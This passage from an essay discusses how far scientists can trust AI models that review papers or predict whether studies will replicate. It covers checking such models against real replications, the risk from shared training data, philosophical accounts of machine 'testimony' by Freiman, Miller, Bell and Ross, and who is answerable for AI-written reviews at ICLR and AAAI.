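The harm a mistake does depends on what the model is used for, as it does with an evaluator's pass mark. If scientists use the model to choose which studies to repeat and it wrongly marks a sound one as doubtful, they do some unnecessary work. If a funding agency uses it to decide whose funding to end, the same mistake counts against researchers who did a good study.

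### Who evaluates the evaluator?

A scientist who cannot check a paper may ask a model to assess it. She cannot check the model either, so she needs an evaluator for it, and if that evaluator is also a model, she has the same problem with the evaluator. This happened on a small scale at ICLR, where a system that sent suggestions to reviewers first had to pass automated reliability tests that also used language models.

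In practice, the regress can stop when somebody compares the model's answers with results that do not depend on it. Predictions about whether studies will replicate can be checked against later replications, provided that someone recorded the predictions first. A conference could insert known errors into papers and count how many an AI reviewer finds. People still have to carry out these checks honestly and competently, and a replication can go wrong. But a psychologist rerunning an experiment is unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes, just as the engineers who measured pollution in Gujarat did not depend on the first auditor's readings.

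Such checks are slow and expensive. SCORE examined 3,900 papers and repeated 164 studies. An accuracy of 76% measured on 132 replications has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Nobody can quickly repeat a study that followed people for years, yet according to AI Snake Oil, Yang's team proposed their model especially for studies that are hard to replicate. Users must assume that the model works as well on those studies as it did on easier ones. Once authors adapt to the model, earlier test results may no longer apply, so the checks have to continue.

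A second model's agreement does not remove the need for further checks if both models learned from the same data, because they may share the same errors. This risk is especially high for models that predict replication, because so few studies have been repeated that different teams train on many of the same ones. Agreement with human experts is better evidence if the experts have a good record. SCORE's experts had one, but its AI systems did not agree with them closely enough to show that the systems were reliable.

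### Does a model give testimony?

An AI reviewer may produce the sentence "This result is unlikely to replicate." A scientist who believes this because it came from the model seems to be doing something much like accepting a colleague's testimony. But most philosophical accounts hold that a person who testifies intends to communicate something, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, assumes that present AI systems have no intentions.

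Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller responded to this difficulty in 2020 by keeping the word "testimony" for people, who can answer for what they say and have a moral standing that machines lack. They called machine output that is sufficiently similar to testimony "quasi-testimony". Freiman later defined "AI-testimony" as output that expresses a proposition, that no human was directly involved in producing, and that people experience as they would human testimony. Bell objects that this definition leaves out some important cases. A student might generate several essays with language models and hand in the best one. A professor who realises this could still learn something from the essay, but it might not count as AI-testimony because a human selected it.

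Bell thinks new definitions do little to tell people when to rely on a model. He proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as a physicist might use one system to model another. A conclusion about people then applies to the AI system if the system has the features that make the conclusion true of people, and no known difference undermines it. For example, Goldman's advice about choosing between two experts depends on their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree. Bell thinks AI systems have counterparts to all of these. He thinks they have no counterpart to an expert's sincerity, but that sincerity makes no difference to the choice. He does not expect the method to work for questions that depend on how a system works internally.

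The comparison can mislead if the imagined expert is too ordinary. Ten psychologists who agree about a paper probably had different teachers and read different studies, while ten models may have learned from the same few hundred replications. Bell allows for adjusting the imagined testifier, so one could picture ten students who had the same teacher and studied the same cases. But someone would have to know about the shared training data to think of doing this.

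Bell's main example of his method is an argument by the philosopher Amber Ross. Ross (2024), in *AI and the expert*, points out that patients reasonably follow doctors whose reasoning they could not understand. They can do this because institutions certify doctors and can take away their licences. She suggests that people may similarly defer to an opaque model when three conditions hold:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale.
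- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available.

These conditions only make deference possible. The model must also be trustworthy, and the benefits of using it must outweigh both the harm from its mistakes and the harm from leaving the task undone. Rating 14,000 psychology papers probably meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, because Altmejd and colleagues found that basic features such as sample size and effect size help predict replication, and a simple formula can use those features.

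Ross admits that AI has no long history of certification like medicine's. She speculates that counting a model's training epochs could be one substitute for the passage of time. But an epoch is one pass through the same training data, so the number of epochs doesn't show how the model handles new cases. She also suggests developing several models with different designs and data to see whether they agree, and thinks there may be no better way to establish trust. For models that predict whether studies will replicate, repeating some of the studies is a better test.

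### What difference it makes to a scientist

If a model's verdict were testimony, a scientist might be entitled to accept it unless she had a reason to doubt it, and someone would be answerable if it were false. She could have that entitlement even if the verdict weren't testimony, since Burge extended his version of it to computers. But it would help her little here, because the record of replication models already gives her reasons for doubt.

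Who is answerable for a review matters more. At ICLR, a human reviewer decided which of the AI's suggestions to accept, so the finished review was her testimony and she might have to defend it. At AAAI, nobody had to vouch for each sentence of an AI review. An author who receives a false criticism from such a system can complain to the organisers about its use, but they may know no more than the author about why it produced that criticism.

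*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) focuses on what a model's users need and avoids the question of whether the model has beliefs or intentions. It requires a system to make its limits clear, let people inspect and challenge the basis of its output, and treat them as people whose knowledge counts. A tool that scores a paper low because its authors write English in an unfamiliar style could fail all three requirements, even if it were accurate on average.

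The first two requirements are much easier to meet for some statements than for others. If an AI review says that a paper's control group had only 12 people, the author can look it up, so it hardly matters whether the statement was testimony. If the review gives the finding a 30% chance of replicating, she can't use the paper to check whether that is right. She would need to know how often similar findings with that score later replicated, and who counted them.
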